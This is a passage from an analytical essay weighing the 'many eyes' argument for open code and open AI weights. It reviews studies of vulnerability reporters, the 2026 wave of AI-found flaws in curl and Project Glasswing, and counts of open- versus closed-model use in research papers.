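More importantly, this data covers only people who changed the code, because Meneely took their names from the log of who changed each file. The log leaves out anyone who read a file and found nothing wrong, and anyone who emailed a report to the security team but left the repair to others. People who change code can also add flaws, which is not a risk when someone only reads it. Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013), in *When a patch goes bad*, traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to 124 changes that contributed to them.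 A change was twice as likely to have contributed to one of these vulnerabilities when its author was new to that part of the code.

Outside researchers who study a released model are more like reviewers than programmers, because they can alter their own copies without changing the developer's. So a result about too many programmers working on one file gives little reason to fear that too many researchers will study one model.

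*An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues, 2014) examined code review in Chromium, the open source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Chromium developers review one another's changes. The study covered 159,254 of these reviews, 185,948 code changes, and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviews missed and people found after release.

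Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the team accounted for file size. This is weaker evidence against Linus's law than it seems, because projects don't assign reviewers at random. A complicated or risky change probably attracts more reviewers, and adjusting for file size removes only part of that effect. To find out whether an extra reviewer helps, someone would have to compare similar changes that received different numbers of reviewers for unrelated reasons.

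The other main finding was that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. This is also a correlation, but the way projects assign reviewers is less likely to explain it, since a project would presumably send its riskiest code to these people. The finding suggests that reviewers' security experience matters more than their number.

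General experience may not be a substitute. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in the related Chromium OS project that had caught a vulnerability with reviews that had missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss a vulnerability when the change involved many files or directories, and less likely when it was meant to fix a bug. They were also more likely to miss one if they had more reviewing experience, possibly because the most experienced reviewers get the hardest changes or have less time for each one.

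Raymond's evidence came mainly from ordinary bugs and may not apply to vulnerabilities. In *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015) compared 374,686 bugs in Chromium with 703 vulnerabilities. They found only a weak association, and the files with the highest density of bugs were not the ones with the highest density of vulnerabilities.

### Who reports vulnerabilities

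The study closest to Raymond's idea, *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, 2021), counts the people who report flaws in four open source projects: the Linux kernel, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's products, including Firefox. It uses security notices, bug trackers and other public records to identify 2,193 people and organisations that reported 4,756 CVEs, about 84% of the total for those projects.

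About 20% of the reporters, more than 400 people and organisations, made around 80% of the reports. Even this core group is much larger than most companies' security teams. Reports were more concentrated at Mozilla, where 22% of reporters made 78% of them, than at Apache, where 41% made 59%.

In both Linux and Mozilla, roughly half of each year's reporters had never reported a vulnerability in the project before, which meant 40 to 90 newcomers a year. Many did not stay long. Even among the ten most productive Linux reporters, the median time between first and latest report was only three years, compared with more than eight at Mozilla. A project that stopped attracting newcomers would probably soon receive fewer reports.

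Only 35% of the individuals who reported vulnerabilities had ever contributed code to any of the four projects. Reporters also tended to specialise. Just 83 had found vulnerabilities in more than one project, and for half of those with more than 20 reports, a single broad type of flaw, such as errors in handling memory, made up at least 45% of their findings. This supports Raymond's point that different people notice different problems. Alexopoulos and colleagues also cite interviews by Votipka and colleagues with 25 in-house testers and independent hackers. The two groups looked for vulnerabilities in quite different ways, so a project would benefit from having both.

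This is some of the best evidence that a large and changing crowd contributes to security. But it doesn't show how much would be lost without the occasional reporters, because the core group might have found the same flaws later. The data also omit everyone who searched and found nothing, and they include no closed product for comparison. Closed products have outside finders too, as Ozment's work with Microsoft's security bulletins showed.

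Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and 21 for Apache Tomcat, a server program. In both projects, the number of people who contributed vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. That could mean that extra people get more flaws fixed, or equally that a project calls on more people when it has more flaws to fix.

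### Paying people to look

Some of these reporters worked for money. In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated how many reports each project owed to bounties. Their low estimate includes only reports with a confirmed payment, and their high estimate includes every report by anyone who had ever received one:

| Project | CVEs | Share linked to bounties |
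|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 2,195 | 27–55% |
| PHP | 638 | 22–33% |
| Apache web server | 249 | 6% |
| Linux kernel | 2,566 | 0–2% |

Linux therefore attracted plenty of reports with almost no bounties, but many of the reviewers in the many-eyes argument are salaried employees rather than volunteers. Companies such as Google, Red Hat and the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 contributed many of the Linux reports. Across the four projects, about half of all reports came from people who gave an affiliation, and Mozilla's own staff accounted for a third of the reports on its products.

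Closed software companies can also offer bounties and hire testers, but openness lets other organisations study the code for their own reasons, without the vendor's invitation. Google and Red Hat, for example, have reason to study Linux because they rely on it. An AI developer could similarly pay outsiders to test a closed model, while releasing the weights would let companies that build on the model examine it at their own expense. Whether they do will depend on how much they have at stake and whether they can afford the staff and computing power.

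Flaws in public source code may go unnoticed for years even when the software is widely used. Much of the web depended on OpenSSL to encrypt its traffic, and the library's source code had been public since its first release in December 1998. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. It had been in released versions for about two years. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, later said that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" in such cases.

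*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) describes the response to Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had no policy for preparing and publishing releases. The developers of OpenBSD made their own version, LibreSSL, to improve its security and code quality. The Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund open source projects that the internet depends on, and OpenSSL was among the first it supported. In late 2014, the initiative supported the OpenSSL team's first face-to-face meeting, where members drafted a release strategy, a coding style guide and a security policy.

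OpenSSL's code was as open before Heartbleed as afterwards, so openness can't explain the improvement. The project needed money, organisation and people with a reason to examine the code. Closer examination can also make a project's record look worse for a while, because it reveals flaws that had been there for years. OpenSSL's published vulnerabilities alone might have made it seem safest when hardly anyone was checking.

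## What happened when AI tools began reading open code

In 2026, AI models became good enough at finding flaws that searching a large program for them cost very little. This was close to a natural experiment on the many-eyes argument, because most of the code had been public for years and the main change was how much of it was read. The experiment was not clean, because the models were becoming more skilled as well as cheaper.

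### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. About 50 partner organisations searched their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these scans had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by May 22, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical in severity.

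Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 candidates. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity.

News reports gave conflicting figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported 1,726 confirmed flaws, and its summary placed more than 10,000 severe flaws in open source projects. Anthropic's own update reported 1,587 confirmed flaws and placed the 10,000 in the partners' software. The Next Web's 1,726 may include milder flaws, as its count of 97 patches does. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's update.

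Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, about 530 high or critical flaws. They had patched 75. The figures for flaws of every severity come from the company's public dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted in May and which Anthropic (2026) last updated in November:

| Flaws in open source projects | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
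|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. The May figure was low partly because most of the reports were new, and Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. The figure also leaves out some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. But Anthropic acknowledged that many maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

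Many findings had not reached a maintainer. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they had reviewed, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 without an independent check. The firms had not yet reviewed the other 31,590 candidates. The 94% confirmation rate may not hold for those, because the programme prioritises the most serious findings.

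"Confirmed" is also a loose standard, since it includes bugs that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic's published list showed only 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard showed 421.

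Garrity found 18 cases in which the project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. A finding can therefore lose value while it waits for review.

### From false reports to too many good ones

Anthropic's figures describe one company's programme, while the records of curl show how the change affected a project that many people were searching at once. Flaws in curl, a file transfer program, had typically survived for more than seven years. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and leader, estimates that it has some thirty billion installations. He wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that in September 2025 seven maintainers handled its security reports, which arrived three or four times a week.

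Curl's bug bounty paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. In 2025, people increasingly used AI to write reports of flaws that did not exist. One report, which Stenberg later showed in the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, named a function that curl does not have and included invented output from a debugging tool. According to LWN, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, banned some of them and publicly shamed others, but the false reports continued. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

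The false reports then almost disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) said that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. By May the project received more than one report a day, or four to five times the 2024 rate. On one day that month it received 18, which Stenberg said was as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier. For several days in October it received about ten a day.

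The improvement probably had more to do with better models than with the end of the bounty. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from 27 other open source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. Reports also increased after curl stopped paying for them. In the earlier records, money and employers largely explained who searched for flaws, but people need less of a reason to search when it takes only a few minutes.

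Some of those searching for vulnerabilities now also had a product to sell. AISLE (2026), which sells an AI security tool, advertised that it had found six new vulnerabilities in curl, more than twice as many as the nearest competing AI platform. A widely used program with public code is convenient for demonstrating such a tool, and the program's users benefit from the competition.

The extra reading led to the discovery of more flaws. Curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in its history when Stenberg counted them in May 2026. By mid-November, the team had confirmed 81 in 2026, compared with the roughly 50 he had expected in April for the entire year.

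One careful search was not enough to find them. In early May someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for Stenberg, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Yet by June 12 the project had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. AISLE's six were among the 18 that curl published with that release, and one was the oldest security issue anyone had reported in the program.

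Different searchers evidently still notice different problems, even when most of them use AI. A single audit can therefore prove little. Someone who knew only about the Mythos scan might have concluded that curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities.

Most of the new findings were minor. Every vulnerability that curl published between late 2023 and September 2026 was of low or medium severity. A serious one followed in October 2026, and the team brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix it. That release fixed at least 24 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. A count of vulnerabilities gives the serious flaw the same weight as any other, although it probably mattered more to users than all the others combined.

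### When is a bug a vulnerability?

In November 2026 curl received 45 reports at once from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open source projects whose maintainers sign up for it. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg described how the team assessed them:

| The team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

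The report in the last row had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

By this count 91% of the reports described a real problem, close to the rate at which security firms confirmed the Glasswing findings, but only 11% described a vulnerability. The two programmes' success rates can therefore look nearly identical or very different, depending on whether "confirmed" means that the bug exists or that it endangers anyone. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have qualified a year earlier.

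Stenberg observed that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into. They try unusual sequences of commands and combinations of options, and curl allows an almost unlimited number of these. He was glad to learn of the bugs, but wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

People who count safety findings about AI models face the same difficulty, because the number of reproducible failures doesn't show how many are safety problems. With enough automated attempts, someone can make almost any model give a bad answer to some strange prompt. Whether that is a safety problem depends on how likely a real user is to write something similar, how much harm the answer could do, and whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

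### Checking costs more than finding

Stenberg's talk included an example from Contrast Security, a software security company. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Paying engineers to review each finding for 30 minutes would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of fixing any flaws.

The improvement in report quality increased curl's workload. Stenberg said in his talk that assessing a report takes hours or days, that better reports take longer, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. A maintainer can close a report about a nonexistent function in minutes, but has to understand a detailed and technically correct one before deciding it is harmless. AI-written reports are also very long, and several people often send the same one.

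By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his time on security reports. Curl's maintainers refused to accept any in July so that they could rest, and they spent part of the month on features and documentation they had neglected. None of the companies that use curl responded by buying a support contract, although Stenberg had promised to keep helping paying customers during the break.

On October 26, curl began handling reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, called the change part of a survival strategy. Previously, only the security team and the reporter could see a report until curl published a fix. Now anyone can help judge whether the flaw is real, write the patch or check it. Researchers with AI tools were already examining each new set of fixes for mistakes, and Stenberg hoped they would do so before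 the release instead of after.

In effect, curl is applying the many-eyes argument to checking flaws as well as finding them. The drawback is that attackers learn about minor flaws sooner. That drawback may be growing. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article in which Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. It is too early to tell whether enough volunteers will help curl to make the tradeoff worthwhile.

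GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tested having specialists check AI bug reports before maintainers saw them. The pilot, Codename MDASH, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it, which took about two days per project.

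By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, a much larger share than the 12% in Anthropic's programme. But the six projects had all received money from a GitHub security fund and may have been unusually able to respond, and Anthropic reported flaws to more than a hundred times as many projects. Still, a maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes, and that the checked reports with suggested fixes made the work much more efficient.

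Only 14 of the 55 fixes had appeared in an official release. Most users were therefore still running the vulnerable code, and would be until the projects published new versions and users installed them.

The pilot depended on a large company willing to lend its experts. Few projects have that kind of help, and many are receiving more work of every sort. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open source contributors and maintainers. Maintainers estimated that about a quarter of the proposed code changes they received were low-quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors.

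Maintainers of large projects reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, even though large projects can divide the work among more reviewers. Burnout was their main worry. These figures are estimates by people who may have been especially keen to answer, and they concern code changes, which can be poor in different ways from vulnerability reports. The category also counts AI-generated work as a problem even when it is good. Still, the answers suggest that a project can gain contributors much faster than it gains reviewers it trusts.

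AI may also help with the shortage of checkers. Three in four of the maintainers already used it to vet submissions, mostly to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Stenberg found that AI reviewers often spotted a problem or two that people had missed in a complicated change, but he did not think they were good enough to replace human reviewers. If they become good enough, the shortage could ease quickly.

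### What companies found in closed code

These results show that AI tools can find many flaws in open code with little effort. Showing that openness was responsible would require a comparison with closed code, whose owners can use the same tools.

Within a month, most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Microsoft ran MDASH on Windows and in May 2026 patched 16 new flaws in its networking and authentication code.

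Companies also began releasing more security fixes. In his talk, Stenberg listed totals from spring 2026, including 167 flaws fixed by Microsoft, at least 450 by Oracle and at least 52 by Apple, up from 20. One of his slides read "Going proprietary is no fix". The totals don't show who found the flaws or whether they used AI, but they give no sign that closed programs had fewer left to find.

Companies may also fix their own code faster. Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Security, a tool that runs on one of its publicly available models, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference from its open source results to the fact that these customers were repairing their own code, while open source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on private coordination with them. The comparison is rough, because the customers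 chose which flaws to work on and Anthropic did not report how severe those flaws were.

Firefox's experience suggests that having paid maintainers matters more than keeping code secret. Its source code is public, but Mozilla pays people to maintain it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. That is closer to the experience of the companies with closed code than to curl's, and it fits Schryen's earlier conclusion that a vendor's policy affects patching more than openness does.

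Openness still affected who could search. Anthropic could scan more than 1,000 open source projects on its own initiative. Under its disclosure policy, it looks for flaws in closed software only with appropriate authorisation. AISLE likewise needed no invitation to study curl. A closed program gets this kind of attention only if its owner arranges it, and owners who neglect security are probably the least likely to do so.

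How much this matters depends partly on how well AI tools work without source code. Companies usually distribute closed programs as compiled processor instructions, which are much harder for people to understand than source code. If AI tools can analyse compiled programs almost as well as source code, Anderson's λ (the factor by which lacking the source slows a search) is close to 1, and publishing the source does little to help outsiders find flaws. If the tools work much better with source code, publishing it helps outside defenders a great deal, but it also helps attackers.

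The best way to measure the effect of source access would be to run the same tool on the same programs with and without the source code, and have the same people check the findings. The results from Glasswing, curl and the GitHub pilot all came from searchers who had the source, so they show how many flaws capable readers can find, but not how many of those flaws the readers would have missed without it.

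Outsiders can search a compiled program on their own computers for as long as they like, but they cannot examine a closed AI model's weights in any form. Better tools for analysing compiled code would not help them study a closed model, so publishing weights could add more to what outsiders can discover than publishing source code does.

Access to weights could also help researchers check reported flaws, because they can test a claim on an identical copy of the model without waiting for the developer. But they would need time and computing power, and curl's experience suggests that people who have both become scarce once reports are easy to produce.

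## How often published papers use open and closed models

Flaws in public code sometimes went unnoticed for years because few people had both a reason and the means to examine the code. The same could happen with public weights, so it matters how many researchers work with open-weight models. Several teams have counted how often published papers use open and closed models. Their counts measure the volume of research involving AI models, most of which is not about safety.

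### Language research

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. These are nearly all the papers listed there from 2018 to June 2026, including workshop papers. The team was mainly concerned that others can't repeat research that used closed models once companies retire them, but it recorded open-weight models too.

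The team gave the text of each paper, without its bibliography, to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. Gemma listed every model that the authors had run and copied a short quotation as evidence for each. Running a model included prompting it, training it or testing it as a comparison, but not just citing it. The team then used fixed rules to sort the names into closed models, open-weight large language models, and older language models such as Google's BERT.

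The researchers compared 425 of the extracted models, from 100 papers, with the original PDFs and found an average accuracy of 94.6%. They also repeated the whole extraction with a second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and its results matched Gemma's 96.7% of the time. The manual check covered only names that Gemma had listed, so it could not reveal models that Gemma had missed. The second extraction could reveal some of these, although both language models may miss the same names.

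Of the 42,019 papers published since the start of 2023, 47.8% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 53.6% used at least one open-weight model. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the papers that used a closed model. The 47.8% figure excludes closed models from other companies, which only 1,716 papers used.

These averages hide a rapid change, which is clearest at the field's three main conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL:

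| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 2,430 | 3,139 | 4,955 | 2,650 |
| Used a closed model | 33% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Used an open-weight model | 23% | 67% | 82% | 88% |
| Used an older model such as BERT | 82% | 59% | 44% | 31% |

A paper appears in one row for each kind of model it used. In 2026 the closed and open-weight shares add up to 153%, so at least 53% of the papers must have used both, and at most 12% used a closed model without an open-weight one. The share of papers that used a closed model roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025 and then stayed level, so open-weight models did not displace closed ones at these conferences.

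Anyone can also download most of the models in the last row, including BERT. Language researchers were fine-tuning these models and studying their internals years before ChatGPT. The rise from 23% to 88% was therefore partly a switch from old open-weight models to new ones that could do much more.

### Mostly small models

A model's size is its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of the open-weight mentions for which Dong and colleagues could determine a size. The median was 8 billion, and the mean was 24.9 billion because a few models were far larger. More papers used a 7-billion-parameter model (12,198) than a 70-billion-parameter one (4,605). These figures may understate the use of very large models, because 19% of open-weight mentions gave no size and the names of some of the largest models, such as DeepSeek-R1,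 do not include one.

Hardware probably explains much of this. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers from eight AI conferences between 2022 and 2024, all on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Meta's Llama models were the most used, followed by OpenAI's GPT models. The median paper used four GPUs, the chips that run and train AI models. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia A100, the most common chip in these papers. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two A100s to run, and ordinary fine-tuning needs several times as much memory.

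The median of four GPUs may be too low. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs its authors had used. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors, and in 46% of the cases with both a published figure and a survey answer, the authors had used more GPUs than they published, often for experiments they left out of the paper. Still, few academic teams seem to have had the hardware to do much with the largest open-weight models.

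Cost also affects who uses the weights. Dong and colleagues found that in 2025, countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was 10 percentage points higher had about 32% higher GDP per person. The link for closed models was weaker, at 14%, and not statistically significant that year. Use of open-weight models above 70 billion parameters was also concentrated in fewer institutions than use of any other kind of model. These correlations are consistent with hardware costs limiting who uses open weights, since API users do not have to buy hardware, but wealthy countries also differ in many other ways.

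### Use across the sciences

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched a much broader collection of 21 million full-text papers from all fields. A dictionary of model names produced matches in 339,787 of them, but many of these papers had not used a language model. Dunivin removed them in three steps:

- Some model names have other meanings. SOLAR is a language model, but "solar" in a scientific paper usually refers to the sun. For ambiguous names, a trained classifier judged from the surrounding text whether the authors meant the model.
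- Another classifier judged whether the authors had used the model or only discussed it. In tests it matched its training labels on 89% of passages. A DeepSeek model had written those labels, after Dunivin checked its judgement against 150 passages coded by hand.
- The last classifier removed statements in which authors disclose that they used AI for help with their writing or similar tasks.

About half of the papers survived. Of these, 157,446 appeared between January 2023 and June 2026.

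Dunivin then separated papers that used one family of models, such as GPT or Llama, from those that used several. Dunivin reasoned that researchers who use one family have usually chosen it as a tool, while papers that use several often compare them and include both open and closed models for completeness. About 40% of the papers used a single family. This division is rough and fits some safety research badly. For example, someone who studies the internal workings of Llama alone uses one family, but as the subject of the research rather than as a tool.

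In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight model, and 87.2% of multi-family papers included at least one. The shares for individual families were:

| Family | Weights | Single-family papers | Multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Closed | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly open | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | Open | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (Google) | Closed | 6.2% | 32.9% |
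| Claude (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | Mostly open | 0.8% | 12.1% |

GPT's share of single-family papers was 80.9% in 2023. Most of the recent growth in open-weight use came from Chinese models, especially Qwen, which made up half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers. Llama's share of single-family papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. Its share of multi-family papers peaked at 58.7% in 2024.

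Attention to Llama faded even though its weights remained available, so releasing weights evidently doesn't guarantee lasting attention. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models in published papers and found that researchers are moving on from models faster. Use peaked about four years after release for models released in 2019, but after about two years for those released in 2022. A model's release year predicted how long it stayed in use much better than its other characteristics did. However, nearly all the models in that analysis had open weights, so it can't show whether openness keeps a model in use longer.

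### The role of Chinese institutions

Dunivin also found that single-family papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model, after adjusting for date and research field. If 30% of other single-family papers used one, for example, about 49% of these papers would.

Between 2023 and 2026, the open-weight share among papers with known affiliations rose from 12.8% to 35.8%. Chinese institutions accounted for 44.0% of that increase, although they produced only 24.8% of the papers in 2026. They favored Chinese models specifically. Dunivin estimates that in 2026, among papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no apparent link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%, respectively.

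The exact numbers are doubtful because some papers lack country data. Dunivin could find a country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, which helps explain why the open-weight share is 35.8% among single-family papers with a known country and 44.0% among all single-family papers. Papers by authors with Chinese names were also more likely to lack a country in 2026, so Chinese institutions may have contributed more than estimated.

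Dunivin concluded that scientists are not turning to open models in general. If Chinese researchers chose models for their openness, they should also have used Llama and Mistral more than other researchers did, but they did not. That seems right, but the data do not show why anyone chose a model. Price, performance in Chinese and ease of access could all have mattered, and open weights can affect each of them. A university can download Qwen, run it on its own machines and train it further on Chinese text, even if no one there cares about openness as a principle.

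### The balance in mid-2024

In an earlier count, more papers named closed models than open-weight models. For *Position*, Xu, Ding and Bu (2025) searched papers posted on arXiv by June 1, 2024, and found 6,198 that named a specific language model in the title or abstract. Of these, 2,982 named only closed models, 2,283 named only open-weight models and 933 named both. Closed models appeared in 63% of the papers and open-weight models in 52%. Although *Position* is about language models in healthcare, only 404 of the papers were medical.

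Closed models were more popular in research on computers and society and on human-computer interaction. Xu and colleagues thought researchers in these fields mainly wanted the strongest available reasoning. Open-weight models were more popular in machine learning, where more researchers study training itself. This suggests that access to weights matters much more for some research questions than for others.

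### Why the shares differ

The highest open-weight share for a whole collection comes from Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, who examined about half a million papers that cited foundation models. They found that 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open-weight. The figures from the various studies are not measuring the same thing:

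| Study | What the share is a share of | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | arXiv papers that name a language model in the title or abstract, to June 2024 | 52% |
| Dong and colleagues | All language research papers, 2023 to June 2026 | 53.6% |
| Dong and colleagues | Papers at the three main language conferences, 2026 | 88% |
| Dunivin | Papers that used one model family, 2026 | 44.0% |
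| Dunivin | All papers that used a language model, 2026 | 72% |
| Trišović and colleagues | Scientists' uses of foundation models of any type, since 2019 | 78% |

The 72% combines Dunivin's two groups, weighted by their numbers of papers.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Trişović and colleagues included models that process images, which made up 62% of all use and are often small, old and free to download. They also counted models like BERT as open-weight, while Dong and colleagues put those in a separate category. Trişović and colleagues' data end in 2024, when closed models had a small share. But from 2020 to 2023, use of closed models grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open-weight models.

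The denominators also differ. Dong's team divided by every paper in the archive, including those that used no large language model, while Dunivin divided only by papers that used one.

The studies also count different things, so they would produce different shares from identical papers, though none of their methods is wrong. Suppose a paper tests Llama and Qwen for bias, uses GPT-4 to grade their answers, and names only Llama in its abstract. Xu's method would record a paper about an open-weight model. Dong's would count the paper once as open-weight and once as closed. Dunivin's would put it in the multi-family group, and the method of Trišović and colleagues would count three uses, two of them open-weight.

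Counting mentions is the least reliable approach. Of the 108,514 papers citing the models in Trišović's later study, she classified only 22,504 as having used one. The earlier study estimated that treating every citation as a use would overstate foundation model use by 160%. Counting from abstracts understates use, because abstracts leave out many of the models used. Only 15% of the papers in Xu's count named both open and closed models, while at least 29% of papers at the main language conferences in 2024 used both.

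### What a share cannot show

Researchers can use an open-weight model without having its weights, because many companies run such models on their own servers and sell access through an API. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used two DeepSeek models through an API to sort conference papers by topic. Counting papers by the models they use would classify this as open-weight research, although the work needed only black-box access.

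Trišović and colleagues came closer to measuring use of the weights. They found that scientists customised the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, in 40% of their uses of open-weight models and 18% of their uses of closed ones. In the other 60% of open-weight uses, researchers left the weights unchanged. Some may have studied the model's internals, but others only sent it prompts. CSET has looked more closely at what researchers do with the weights.

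Dong and colleagues also did not record whether a model was the subject of an experiment, a point of comparison or a tool for labelling data. In the bias example, GPT-4 only grades answers, but it counts as much as the models under study. Some of the 65% of recent conference papers that used a closed model may therefore not have investigated one.

Most importantly, the share of papers that use open-weight models does not show how many of those papers would exist without open weights. If 880 of a field's 1,000 papers use an open-weight model, the share is 88% whether only 80 of them needed one or most did.

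*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that researchers often leave their choice of model unexamined, so their papers seldom show why they chose an open or closed one. Convenience may be one reason. In Trišović's sample, models with an API gained about five times as many uses as similar models without one, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference.

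The counts are also weak evidence about safety research in particular, because it makes up a small share of AI papers. Silva classified 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The definition of safety was narrow. It covered subjects such as misuse, loss of control and interpretability, and left most work on bias and privacy to a separate ethics category. Even together, the two categories made up about 12% of papers in 2025.

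Safety researchers may also depend on weights more than other researchers do. About 38% of the safety papers analysed a model's internals, compared with 2% of the ethics papers. Such analysis requires white-box access of some kind. Most safety papers appeared at machine learning conferences, which the ACL Anthology does not cover, so the shares from language research may not represent them well.

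The number of safety papers in Silva's collection rose from 160 in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025, while open-weight models were spreading through language research. These models may have contributed to the rise, but ChatGPT had also drawn far more attention to AI risks, and the conferences were growing. Ethics researchers could download the same models, yet their share of papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Better access to models was therefore not enough to make every kind of research on AI's harms grow faster than the field, although ethics researchers had less use for the weights.

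## What researchers do with weights, and how much of it is safety work

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of the Georgetown research centre CSET, studied what people do with open weights. They read hundreds of papers for *The Use of Open Models in Research* and recorded how the researchers had used each model.

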